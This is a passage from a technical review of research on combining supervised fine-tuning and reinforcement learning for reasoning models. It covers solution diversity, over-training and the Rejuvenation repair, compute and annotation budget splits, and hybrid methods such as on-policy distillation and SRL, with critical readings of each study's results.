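The method needs no language model and processed 2.1 million solutions in about three hours on one CPU node. However, most of the fingerprints describe the form of the reasoning rather than the mathematical idea. The calculus and geometric solutions to DeepSeek's square-root problem could look almost the same if both go from setup through deduction and computation to a conclusion. Two solutions that use the same idea would have different fingerprints if only one included an extra check. The fingerprint for OMEGA, a set of mathematics problems, comes closer to the idea because it includes labels for strategies such as substitution, symmetry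 and case analysis.

### What varied routes changed after RL

The largest experiment used RLVE, a collection of computer-generated puzzles with adjustable difficulty. One copy of OLMo3-7B trained on 50,000 diverse solutions and another on 50,000 solutions similar to one another, all from the same 64 puzzle families. Both then trained for 75 GRPO updates on all 384 families. On the families missing from the supervised data, the copy trained on diverse solutions had a pass@8 16.9 points higher than the other copy's.

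With eight attempts at each test puzzle, the diverse copy solved 1,133 puzzles that the other copy missed, while the other solved only 53 that the diverse copy missed. The reported overlap implies that the diverse copy solved about 2,300 of the 5,682 puzzles and the other about 1,220. The diverse copy also did better on puzzles harder than any in either stage of training.

| Model | Test | Measure after RL | Lead of the diverse set (points) |
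|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-7B | Puzzle families not in the supervised data | Pass@8 | 16.9 |
| OLMo3-7B | Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Pass@64 | 22.2 |
| OLMo3-7B | OMEGA mathematics | Pass@64 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, all solutions by one model | Ten mathematics competitions | Pass@8 | 3.4 to 6.2 |

These leads overstate what a developer would gain, because nobody would normally choose the most similar solutions in a pool. Random selection is a fairer comparison. Zhang and colleagues compared their selector with random choice and several other selection methods on three public collections of solutions, using 100,000 solutions in each case. After 64 RL updates, the average score with their selector was 1.2% to 10.8% higher in relative terms.

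The experiments also don't isolate the effect of training on several approaches to the same problem. The selector picks solutions from the whole pool, so the diverse and similar sets can cover different problems. In one pair of 50,000-solution sets, 5,910 problems had at least two solutions in the diverse set, compared with 10,482 in the similar one. The sets contain the same number of solutions but may differ in total length.

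Two copies of Qwen3-1.7B each trained on twelve solutions per puzzle, written by twelve teachers for one copy and by a single teacher for the other. After RL on another set of puzzles, pass@64 was 35.2% with twelve teachers and 28.0% with one. RL without supervised training reached 12.8%. But the difference between the two copies may come from how good the teachers were rather than how many there were. In a related experiment, data from two teachers led to an average pass@1 of 30.4% on mathematics tests, while data from five led to 21.5%.

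A further experiment rules out that explanation, because a single model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, wrote every solution in the pool. When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 10,000, 25,000 or 50,000 of these solutions, the diverse set produced scores 3.4 to 6.2 points higher at all three sizes. Variety within one teacher's output can therefore help.

Each of these post-RL comparisons uses one training run per dataset, and the RL was short. The runs with a single teacher had only 30 to 50 updates, while the first stage of AceReason's RL had at least 1,200. The differences between AceReason's supervised models shrank during RL, so longer training might shrink these leads too.

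### More problems with mixed results

Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on varied solutions helps a model reach a correct answer on more problems, which gives GRPO more groups with both correct and incorrect attempts to learn from. They checked this before RL with two copies of OLMo3-7B, one trained on 100,000 diverse solutions and the other on 100,000 similar ones. With eight attempts per problem, the diverse copy had both correct and incorrect attempts on 54.7% of the problems, compared with 46.9% for the similar copy and 51.6% for the base model. The diverse copy had slightly lower average accuracy, so anyone choosing by pass@1 would have picked the similar copy.

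However, the sample had only 64 problems. The percentages correspond to 35, 30 and 33 of them, and another eight attempts at each problem could change these counts. The diverse copy in the RLVE experiment also had more mixed groups before RL, which supports the explanation, but neither measurement shows that mixed groups caused the later gains. Zhang and colleagues propose testing this directly by giving both copies the same number of mixed groups during RL. If the lead disappeared, the extra mixed groups would probably explain it.

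### Three solutions to each of 100 problems

In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared training Qwen3-4B-Base on one solution to each of 300 problems with training it on three solutions to each of 100, using 12 passes in both cases.

Their measure of variety tries to capture the idea behind a solution. A language model summarizes each solution in three to five steps, and a second model turns each step into a vector that represents its meaning. If the shorter summary has steps $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and the longer one has steps $b_j$, the distance between them is

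$$D=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min_j\left(1-\cos(a_i,b_j)\right).$$

The measure compares each step in the shorter summary with the closest step in the longer one, so a solution that only adds detail stays close to the original. When Ju and colleagues used it to pick the two most different solutions to a problem, a language-model judge rated the strategies as different in 53% of cases, compared with 27% for random pairs.

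The problems came from OpenThoughts3, which Guha and colleagues had built with 16 answers per question. Surprisingly, for 58% of the 1,600 problems that passed a quality filter, all the remaining solutions used essentially the same strategy. A dataset with many solutions per problem can therefore contain few different strategies for each one.

Training on three varied solutions per problem raised pass@16 by an average of 2.8 points across three tests, while pass@1 hardly changed. The next table separates the choice of problems from the choice of solutions, using pass@16 on the hardest MATH-500 problems before RL.

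| Problems | Solutions to each | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 random | 1 random | 77.4 |
| 100 random | 3 random | 77.2 |
| 100 random | 3 varied | 77.4 |
| 100 with varied solutions | 3 random | 78.4 |
| 100 with varied solutions | 3 varied | 79.3 |

For random problems, neither more solutions nor more varied ones made a difference. Choosing problems that had varied solutions helped, and training on varied solutions to those problems worked best. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the problems, since a problem that allows several strategies may be better training material even with a single solution.

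Ju and colleagues then trained the models in the first and last rows with RL. The model trained on varied solutions scored higher on all three tests at every number of attempts. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, its pass@1 was 61.2%, compared with 56.7% for the other model, a difference of six problems out of 134. The two models' supervised data differed in both problems and solutions, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

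### Variety without a stronger teacher

In all these experiments, another model wrote the solutions, so the student might benefit from the teacher's skill as well as from the variety. The experiments by RRV and colleagues avoid this problem because Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote its own solutions by prescribed methods. For each method, the prompt contained a description and four worked examples. The next table compares average results over six tests for this approach and STaR, an older way for a model to train on its own correct solutions, without prescribed methods.

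| Supervised data | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@64 before RL | Pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 46.3 | 44.2 |
| Own correct solutions (STaR) | 13.0 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| Own solutions by 16 methods | 11.3 | 47.7 | 48.1 |

STaR had the highest pass@1 before RL, but pass@64, which was higher for the models trained on varied solutions, better predicted the results after RL, as Kang and colleagues' results would suggest. RL on the original model lowered coverage by 2 points, while the model trained on 16 methods kept its coverage. Several of the models trained on varied solutions also did better with only two attempts, reaching a pass@2 of 59% to 60% on MATH-500 after RL, compared with 58.1% for STaR and 56.5% for RL alone.

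Solutions from a stronger teacher did not prepare the model better for RL. When RRV and colleagues trained the model on 16 solutions per problem from QwQ-32B, its pass@64 after RL was lower and its pass@1 was similar or lower. QwQ-32B's solutions were also less varied as measured by the Vendi score (10.95 against 13.81). But the model trained on them wrote longer and more repetitive attempts, so the length of the teacher's reasoning may also have contributed to the weaker results.

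The model still had some outside help, since a separate reward model selected among its solutions. The procedure also used a lot of compute. Trying each of 16 methods 128 times on each of 7,112 problems takes about 14.6 million attempts, as many as in a long RL run, although school problems need only short solutions.

In another experiment, RRV and colleagues trained models on solutions that followed the prescribed methods but reached wrong answers. After RL, these models did worse on all six tests than models trained with RL alone. Earlier findings showed little harm from wrong or unfiltered solutions, but those models were scored before RL. They were also trained on solutions from reasoning models, whose failed attempts at hard problems may still contain a lot of good reasoning.

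RL also seems to have taught the model to combine methods. A language-model judge found more than one method in 7 of 30 AIME 2024 solutions (23.3%) before RL and 17 of 30 (56.7%) after it, with one solution per problem.

### When a model has trained too long

Too much supervised training can leave a model that RL barely improves. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, call this a loss of plasticity, meaning the model no longer responds well to further training. They trained EvoLM-4B on mathematics solutions and compared copies saved at three points during that training.

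| Supervised training | Training loss | Entropy | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7 | 23.4 |
| 2 passes | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2 | 30.5 |
| 32 passes | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8 | 27.0 |

The copy trained for 32 passes had the highest pass@1, but its coverage was 3.5 points lower than the two-pass copy's. It had almost memorized its training solutions and usually put nearly all the probability on a single token. It then gained much less from RL, both on problems like those in training and on other tasks.

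A calculation by RRV and colleagues shows how overconfidence can slow learning. Suppose the model chooses a token with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and RL then updates the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. With learning rate $\eta$ and advantage $A$, the probability of that token changes by about

$$\eta A\,\varepsilon^2.$$

If the model instead divides its probability equally among $N$ tokens, the change is about

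$$\eta A\,\frac{1}{N}\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right).$$

The factor after $\eta A$ is 0.0001 for a token with a probability of 99%, but 0.25, or 2,500 times as large, for two equally likely tokens. An overconfident model also rarely tries alternatives, so RL has fewer chances to reward them.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the over-trained model had larger gradients than the moderately trained one, yet its weights moved less during RL. Liu, Liu and colleagues infer that long training had pushed the model into a region where small changes in the weights have large, erratic effects. Large gradients could mostly cancel out if they kept changing direction. A few weights had also moved very far from their original values during supervised training, and the much smaller changes in RL didn't bring them back.

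The number of passes alone doesn't show whether a model has reached this state. Kopiczko and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model still had high coverage after 32 passes, but they didn't follow this training with RL, so their experiment doesn't show how well the model would have continued to learn. Coverage and entropy are better warning signs than the number of passes, and a developer can measure both before starting an RL run.

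### Moving an over-trained model back

Liu, Liu and colleagues propose a repair, called Rejuvenation, for models that have already trained too long. The first step averages the weights of the over-trained model and its base model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{over-trained}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}.$$

Setting $\alpha=0.5$ moves every weight halfway back to its original value, which halves the size of the change but keeps its direction. Liu, Liu and colleagues report that this restores most of the lost entropy while keeping much of the improvement on the training subject.

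The second step looks for the neurons, or individual units in the network, that contribute most to the overconfidence. It compares the two models on sample solutions and finds the positions where their entropy differs most. At each of these positions, it estimates how much every neuron raises the score of the chosen token. It then restores the base-model weights of the neurons with the largest contributions. The estimate is only approximate for some layers, and a high contribution doesn't prove that a neuron caused the overconfidence.

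After this repair, RL improved the over-trained models more on both mathematics and multi-step agent tasks. The repaired models also did better on tasks unlike the training data than models that had stopped supervised training earlier. The method requires the original base model's weights. It is most useful to developers who have no copies of the model from earlier in supervised training, since RL could also start from one of those.

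## Supervised training and reinforcement learning under one budget

A budget can limit the student's compute, the number of training examples or the money spent on annotation. Two training runs can be equal in one of these and differ widely in another, so it matters what each comparison held equal.

Ding and colleagues counted the student model's floating-point operations in exaFLOPs ($10^{18}$ operations). They trained copies of the base model Qwen2.5-7B by SFT on up to 889,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces, each for a different problem. They trained other copies by RL on about 37,000 problems, using GRPO and discarding groups in which all rollouts succeeded or all failed.

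| Training | Score (%) | Type of result |
|---|---|---|
| RL, within 25 exaFLOPs | about 71.5 | Measured |
| SFT, at the same stage | 69.8 | Measured |
| RL, unlimited compute | 74.3 | Fitted ceiling |
| SFT, at its peak | 76.9 | Measured |
| SFT, then RL | 78.1 | Measured |

Reinforcement learning (RL) was ahead of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) early on, then leveled off. SFT improved slowly but for much longer, and running RL from a late SFT checkpoint gave the best result. Reaching that checkpoint took about 1,050 exaFLOPs of SFT alone, roughly forty times the compute at which RL had been ahead.

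The runs used the same base model and tests but different data. To check whether too few problems had limited RL, Ding and colleagues repeated it on the full set of 889,000, and performance again flattened early, at about 71.0. However, they stopped these runs after 400 steps with batches of 64, so the updates could cover at most 25,600 problems, fewer than 3% of the set.

Most of the score comes from easy problems. Of the 2,157 test problems, 1,317 are from GSM8K and only 50 are from AIME, so a model can reach 70% without solving much competition mathematics. The sampling error for a score near 78% is about 0.9 points, which makes the final 1.2-point gain from RL uncertain. Another table in the paper lists the same SFT checkpoint at 77.7%, which would reduce the gain from RL to 0.4 points.

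### Dividing the final score into two parts

To find the best moment to switch, Ding and colleagues started RL from many SFT checkpoints and fitted the sigmoid law to each run. They then divided the ceiling into two parts:

$$A_{\text{post}}=P_{\text{sft}}+PL_{\text{rl}}.$$

Here $P_{\text{sft}}$ is the score when SFT stops, and $PL_{\text{rl}}$, called RL plasticity, is the most that RL could still add to that score. These runs used a revised RL recipe and 62,000 problems. The table shows six of the twelve checkpoints from the largest dataset.

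| SFT compute (exaFLOPs) | Score after SFT | RL plasticity | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34.9 | 69.2 | 13.4 | 82.5 |
| 69.8 | 71.9 | 8.8 | 80.7 |
| 174.6 | 74.1 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
| 349.2 | 76.5 | 6.6 | 83.1 |
| 698.4 | 77.3 | 6.7 | 84.0 |
| 1,365.8 | 76.2 | 7.8 | 84.0 |

Ding and colleagues recommend switching from supervised training to RL when the loss on held-out traces is within 2% of its minimum. On one dataset of easy problems, switching slightly later, after the loss had begun to rise, gave the highest ceiling. RL added much less once the loss was more than 10% above its minimum. Rejuvenation is meant to repair this kind of over-training.

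The evidence against switching to RL early is weaker than this recommendation suggests. Ding and colleagues contrast the ceiling of 80.7 at 69.8 exaFLOPs with the peak of 84.0, but the earliest checkpoint had a ceiling of 82.5. The peak was only 1.5 points higher than that and took twenty times as much SFT compute. A gain of that size could be noise, since the fitted curves typically missed held-out scores by 0.86 points, and repeated runs of a single recipe in Khatri's experiments gave ceilings up to 1.5 points apart.

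Tests outside mathematics give clearer support for waiting to start RL. On GPQA, RL from an early checkpoint reached 51.0%, and RL from a late one reached 57.0%. The late checkpoint had already scored 57.0% before RL, so its lead came from SFT. In a separate experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model reached 74.5% with RL alone, 78.8% when RL followed 33 exaFLOPs of SFT, and 79.8% when it followed 327. These scores were measured after up to 200 RL steps. Most of the benefit came from the first tenth of the SFT compute.

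### How far the ceilings lie beyond the data

Under the sigmoid law, a model has made 90% of its possible gain at

$$C_{90}=C_{\text{mid}}\cdot 9^{1/B},$$

where $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the midpoint of the curve and $B$ its steepness. For the checkpoint with 698.4 exaFLOPs of SFT, the fitted values of 16 exaFLOPs and 1.6 give about 63 exaFLOPs of RL. For the best checkpoint trained on easy problems, the values are 135 and 0.4, and the same formula gives almost 33,000. Nobody would run RL for that long on a 7-billion-parameter model, so this ceiling of 78.8% has little practical meaning.

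The ceiling for RL alone is uncertain too. It was 74.3% in the first comparison but 77.3% with the revised recipe, which is above the SFT peak of 76.9%. The 77.3% figure conflicts with the other numbers in its row, since a starting score of 46.7 and a plasticity of 25.3 add up to 72.0. The claim that SFT alone can beat RL with unlimited compute therefore depends on the RL recipe and on which figure is correct.

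A developer with a fixed budget needs to know the score at that budget rather than the ceiling, and the fitted curves can give a rough estimate of it. Each column in the next table shows a total compute budget for SFT and RL, with RL using whatever remains after SFT.

| SFT compute before the switch | Total 100 | Total 200 | Total 400 | Total 750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34.9 | 79.7 | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.9 |
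| 174.6 | – | 79.9 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| 349.2 | – | – | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| 698.4 | – | – | – | 83.1 |

With a budget of 100 or 200 exaFLOPs, the earliest switch from SFT to RL works best. With 400, a later switch works best, and with 750, stopping SFT at about 350 or 700 makes no difference. These differences are mostly smaller than the uncertainty of the fits, but they suggest that the advice to train SFT until it saturates applies only to large budgets.

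### More traces or harder ones

The same method shows how the supervised data affect the ceiling. Choosing the highest ceiling for each dataset favours datasets with more fitted runs and more noise, so the table also gives the average ceiling over all SFT checkpoints.

| Supervised data | Average trace (tokens) | Highest ceiling | Average ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 selected problems (s1K) | 9,884 | 77.0 | 76.5 |
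| 102,000 easy problems | 2,253 | 78.8 | 77.7 |
| 102,000 random problems | 3,673 | 79.7 | 78.2 |
| 102,000 hard problems | 8,532 | 82.8 | 79.5 |
| 889,000 problems | 3,693 | 84.0 | 82.3 |

Training on more problems raised the ceiling, and so did training on harder ones. The highest ceiling for 102,000 hard problems equals the one Ding and colleagues found for 440,000 random problems. But that hard-problem ceiling comes from a single checkpoint, and the neighbouring checkpoints had ceilings of 77.8 and 80.3. Hard problems also need traces more than twice as long, so each pass over them takes more compute.

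At equal compute, the datasets rank differently before and after RL. After about 174 exaFLOPs of SFT, the model trained on 102,000 random problems had made nine passes over its data and scored 75.5%, while the model trained on 889,000 problems had made about one pass and scored 74.1%. But the fitted RL ceiling was 79.3% for the first model and 81.0% for the second. The same reversal appears at 35 and 104 exaFLOPs. Repeating problems seems to give a better model before RL, while using new problems seems to leave more for RL to improve, as Kang and colleagues also found.

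The lowest held-out loss reached during SFT predicted each dataset's highest ceiling, with a correlation of −0.92. A developer could use this loss to choose between datasets before running RL.

### Costs that the compute figures omit

Ding and colleagues count only the student's operations. They took the 889,000 traces from public datasets, so they did not have to run the teacher, R1, themselves. The traces contain about 3.3 billion tokens. R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes roughly 74 billion operations, so generating the traces took at least 240 exaFLOPs. This is more than the student needs for one pass over them. The estimate leaves out the training of R1 and its failed attempts, and R1 succeeded in only 41% of its attempts on the hard problems.

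A developer whose compute budget had to cover the traces could use 240 exaFLOPs for RL instead. But on the fitted curve, RL without SFT reaches half its gain after 1 exaFLOP and would be almost flat by 240. Counting the teacher's compute therefore raises the total for SFT, but RL alone would gain little from using that compute instead.

Counting operations also understates how much hardware time RL takes. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so generation accounts for a quarter of the operations in ordinary GRPO. Its share of hardware time is larger because a model generates tokens one after another, which leaves processors less busy than in training, where they handle many positions at once.

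The limit of 8,192 tokens per answer makes the scores harder to interpret. It applies to the tests and to most RL runs, while the hard traces average more than 8,500 tokens. A model that imitates such traces will fail some problems only because it runs out of tokens. The limit probably lowers scores after SFT and lets RL raise them easily by teaching the model to finish sooner. Some of the gain counted as plasticity in the decomposition may come from finishing within the limit. Separate results for finished and unfinished answers would show how much.

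### A check on a 3-billion-parameter model

The result for Llama-3.2-3B is much more one-sided. The base model scored 2.1%, and RL alone raised this only to 3.0%. With so few successes, almost every group of rollouts would have contained no correct solutions.

| Supervised data | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 selected problems | 24.2 | 25.0 |
| 102,000 easy problems | 52.4 | 53.9 |
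| 102,000 hard problems | 55.6 | 56.4 |
| 889,000 problems | 67.7 | 70.4 |

SFT provided nearly all the improvement, and the number of problems mattered far more than for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Switching to RL late also helped more here. The best score was 70.4% when RL began after SFT had nearly saturated and 65.5% when it began earlier. These are the best scores measured within 200 RL steps rather than fitted ceilings, so longer RL might have added more.

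### Dividing 20,000 protein examples

The advice is different when the budget is a fixed number of examples. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided 20,000 examples between SFT and GRPO. The task was to predict a protein's functions from its sequence and a description of its context. They scored predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted functions that are correct with the share of true functions the model finds.

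| SFT examples | RL examples | F1, familiar species | F1, new species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 77.1 | 79.5 |
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 94.7 | 96.9 |
| 8,000 | 12,000 | 91.7 | 93.6 |
| 12,000 | 8,000 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| 16,000 | 4,000 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

The best split was 20% SFT and 80% RL, but every mixture did well. The big difference was between training with 4,000 RL examples and training with none. RL rewarded the model for the task's result, while SFT trained it to reproduce whole written explanations. The sample prompt also includes a list of suspected functions, so RL may have quickly taught the model to report them in the right form. If so, part of the improvement from RL comes from learning how to answer rather than from better biological reasoning.

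In a second experiment, Fesser and colleagues divided eight passes over the data between SFT and RL, using models with about 2 billion parameters. Accuracy on unfamiliar problems was highest with one to three passes of SFT, followed by RL. For example, when choosing drug targets for a disease missing from its training data, Qwen3-1.7B reached 77.7% with one pass of SFT and seven of RL, 66.2% with RL alone and 56.8% with SFT alone. On familiar diseases, SFT alone was best, at 86.1%.

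As SFT continued, the model's accuracy at choosing the right target for unfamiliar cell types fell from 60.8% after one pass to 39.2% after four. Eight passes of RL from that point raised it to 95.1%. The decline under SFT seems to contradict Ding's GPQA results, where long SFT helped outside mathematics. But Ding's model saw 889,000 problems, while this one repeated 1,418 examples, which makes it easier to learn patterns specific to those examples.

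Fesser and colleagues also give results after each stage, including continued pretraining on 200,000 general biology documents. The table shows accuracy on unfamiliar problems.

| Training | DNA, 1.7B | DNA, 4B | RNA, 1.7B | RNA, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 66.8 | 18.1 | 19.7 |
| SFT | 72.4 | 75.3 | 56.9 | 58.8 |
| SFT and RL | 89.3 | 91.7 | 69.2 | 74.4 |
| Biology text and SFT | 93.5 | 92.4 | 71.8 | 73.2 |
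| Biology text, SFT and RL | 95.9 | 97.0 | 75.4 | 76.5 |

For both 1.7-billion-parameter models, adding biology text before SFT helped more than adding RL after it. A developer choosing between more solutions and more rollouts may therefore do better to train on text from the subject first, at least when the base model knows that subject poorly. The exact gains are less certain, because another table in the paper gives 81.5% instead of 89.3% for what appears to be the same DNA model after SFT and RL.

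### A wide range of acceptable splits

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, counted annotated examples and looked for a range of good splits instead of a single best one. Their near-optimal region contains every SFT share $r$ with

$$P(r)\ge(1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'}P(r'),$$

where $P$ is the score and $\varepsilon$ is the loss a developer will accept. They tested SFT shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% with budgets of up to 15,000 examples, on school mathematics, instruction following, summarization and helpfulness.

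With a tolerance of 10%, the region spanned 55% to 75% of the possible range for most tasks. A tolerance this large hides differences that other studies treat as important. If the best split scores 80%, any split scoring above 72% is acceptable, so most of Ding's results would count as equally good.

Most of these experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO) for the second stage. DPO learns from existing pairs of better and worse responses, so it needs no rollouts and uses much less compute than GRPO. A smaller set of GRPO runs on Llama models showed a similar pattern with more noise.

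A split that works well for a small model usually works well for a larger one. Wang and colleagues propose testing the five shares on the smallest model in a family, then using the middle of its near-optimal region for the target model. This method met a 5% tolerance in 94.3% of cases with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Always dividing the examples equally met it in only 20% to 60% of cases on the three combinations of task and model they checked.

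They also report that larger models have wider near-optimal regions, but this is partly because the tolerance is defined as a percentage of the best score. A 5% tolerance allows a loss of 1 point when the best score is 20% and 4 points when it is 80%. When the tolerance was a fixed number of points, the trend reversed for Llama models on mathematics.

Measuring the budget in GPU time instead of examples changed the result more. DPO takes two to three times as long per example as SFT, and when the budget was measured in GPU time, the wide region for mathematics shrank to a single tested split at 1 billion parameters. At 8 billion parameters and a 10% tolerance, the region still covered a quarter of the range.

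### A mathematical model of the split

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model with a system simple enough to analyse. Pretraining finds the useful directions in random data, and a one-layer network then learns to make a series of $T$ yes-or-no decisions. SFT gives the network a label for every decision, with a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels wrong, while RL gives it a reward only if all $T$ decisions are correct.

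If each decision is correct with probability $P$, the chance of a reward is

$$P^T.$$

The chance of getting 12 decisions in a row right is one in 4,096 when the network guesses at random ($P=0.5$), but about 7% when $P=0.8$. A little SFT can therefore make rewards hundreds of times more frequent. Patel and colleagues saw a similar effect in OLMo-2 1B on GSM8K. Without SFT, its RL reward stayed near zero at first, while copies with SFT improved sooner.

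Wrong labels limit what SFT can achieve. In one version of the model, the error rate after unlimited SFT approaches

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos(1-2\epsilon)$$

even with excellent pretraining. If 5% of labels are wrong, the network still makes the wrong decision about 14% of the time, and if 20% are wrong, about 30%. RL rewards in the model contain no errors, so RL becomes more attractive as the labels get worse.

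Patel and colleagues then calculated the split of compute between SFT and RL that gives the highest accuracy. Better pretraining raised the best share for RL, because the network earned rewards sooner. A larger fine-tuning budget shifted the best split towards SFT, because longer SFT also improved the final accuracy after RL. Cleaner labels favoured SFT as well. When the budget also covered pretraining, pretraining received the most compute, and the best share for RL rose and then fell as the total budget grew.

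The model helps explain these trends, but developers can't copy its percentages directly. It counts an SFT episode and an RL episode as using the same amount of the budget, even though GRPO has to generate a group of attempts for each problem. It also leaves out the resources needed to obtain labels.

### Why the recommended splits differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the unit. By Ding's accounting, training on one solution costs three units per token, while generating a rollout and training on it costs four. If all texts have the same length, one problem with $N$ rollouts costs $\kappa=4N/3$ times as much as one supervised solution. An SFT share of $s$ in examples then corresponds to a compute share of

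$$\frac{s}{s+\kappa(1-s)}.$$

With 8 rollouts per problem, $\kappa$ is about 10.7. The protein experiment's split of 20% SFT and 80% RL would then be about 2% and 98% when measured in compute, and the training would use almost nine times as much compute as SFT on all 20,000 examples. The experiment applies best to a laboratory with few examples and plenty of compute, while Ding's results apply best to one that can download almost a million traces.

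The starting model also matters. RL from the base model worked immediately for Qwen2.5-7B but hardly at all for Llama-3.2-3B, which fits Patel's prediction that better pretraining favours RL. The estimates from Ding's curves also fit the prediction about budgets, since the best point to switch comes later as total compute grows. Neither comparison changes only one factor, so the results agree with the direction of the predictions but don't test the theory.

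The best split between SFT and reinforcement learning can depend on the test, even for the same model. When Qwen3-1.7B was tested on choosing drug targets, SFT alone scored highest on familiar diseases but about 21 points below the best split on a new disease. Ding's main score comes from mathematics problems much like those in training, and Wang's tests also match their training data. A developer who cares about unfamiliar problems should compare splits on such problems.

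### Imitation and practice in the same update

A developer can avoid choosing a moment to switch by using both kinds of training at once. CoScale-RL alternates between them in separate stages, but other methods combine them in each update. Ding and colleagues tested four:

- LUFFY adds one teacher's solution to every seven rollouts and trains on all eight.
- UPT imitates the teacher on problems where the model does poorly and uses GRPO on the rest.
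- SRFT adds an imitation loss to the RL loss and adjusts their weights as the model becomes more or less certain.
- Prefix-RFT gives the model the beginning of a teacher's solution and lets it write the rest.

LUFFY, SRFT and UPT all did worse than SFT followed by RL on Qwen2.5-7B. LUFFY's fitted ceiling was 72.7%, below the 74.3% for RL alone. SRFT's scores fluctuated 2.6 times as much as those of filtered GRPO. UPT did worse than ordinary GRPO on this model but better than the other RL methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has had more mathematical training. A good result on one base model may therefore be weak evidence of how a method will perform on another.

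These methods used 37,000 problems, so the comparison with SFT on 889,000 also reflects the difference in data. Training on the larger set raised UPT's score from 60.0% to 68.6%, still well below SFT. On Llama-3.2-3B, LUFFY reached 8.5% and UPT 12.2%, against 3.0% for RL alone. Teacher solutions helped where the model rarely succeeded by itself, but plain SFT on 1,000 traces reached twice UPT's score.

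### A teacher that grades the student's attempts

On-policy distillation also combines features of both methods. The student writes an attempt, as in RL, and the teacher computes how probable each possible next token would be at every position. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. One common form of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t \operatorname{KL}\!\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\middle\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\right),$$

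where $y$ is the student's attempt and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

Suppose the student makes an addition error halfway through a solution. GRPO would lower the probability of the whole failed attempt. The teacher can instead assign a low probability to the wrong digit and a high probability to the correct steps before it. The student also learns from positions that its own mistakes lead to, which ordinary SFT doesn't cover. Because the teacher's feedback doesn't depend on success, the student can learn even from a problem on which all its attempts fail.

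Alibaba compared on-policy distillation with RL from the same starting point on its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but used different amounts of compute. Distillation gained 19.4 points on AIME 2024 with 1,800 GPU-hours, while RL gained 12.6 with 17,920. Distillation's lead would probably have been wider if both methods had used 1,800 hours. If training the teacher took the 147,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for R1's reasoning training, and hours on different hardware were comparable, distillation would save compute overall only after about nine such students.

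The method also needs more access to the teacher than ordinary distillation does. The teacher has to process each new attempt and supply its token probabilities, so a dataset of finished solutions isn't enough. These probabilities may also be a poor guide on text unlike anything the teacher would write.

### Rewards for following a teacher's steps

Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL) uses finished solutions but turns them into a series of short RL tasks. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, divide each solution into numbered steps. The model sees the problem and the steps so far, reasons in its own words, and then writes the next step. Its reward depends on how closely that step matches the teacher's:

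$$R=\frac{2M}{T},$$

where $M$ is the length of the matching passages and $T$ is now the combined length of both steps. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. GRPO then compares several attempts at the same step.

Because the model can earn partial rewards, a group of attempts can be informative even if all of them would lead to a wrong final answer. The reward doesn't depend on the private reasoning before each step, so the model can reach the step in its own way. A solution with ten steps provides nine training tasks.

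But a step can closely match the teacher's text and still be wrong. If the teacher writes "n=12" and the model writes "n=17", three of the four characters match, and the reward is 0.75. A correct step that takes another route could score lower. Such cases are less extreme when steps are longer, but the reward still depends on how closely the model follows the teacher's wording and route.

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the s1K problems, which are hard for a model of this size. SFT made the model worse at competition mathematics, and ordinary RL helped only slightly. SRL did substantially better than both, and SRL followed by ordinary RL did best. Ding found that SFT on s1K raised the Qwen2.5-7B base model's score from 46.7% to 74.1%. Both results can be right, because Ding's model had no prior instruction tuning and was tested mostly on school problems.

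Deng and colleagues trained models with SRL and the other methods for up to 30 passes, then chose each method's best checkpoint on 60 held-out problems. Each pass takes more compute with SRL than with SFT, because SRL generates several attempts at every step and SFT generates none. The result shows that a small model can learn more from a thousand hard solutions through SRL than through direct imitation, but not that SRL makes better use of a fixed amount of compute.
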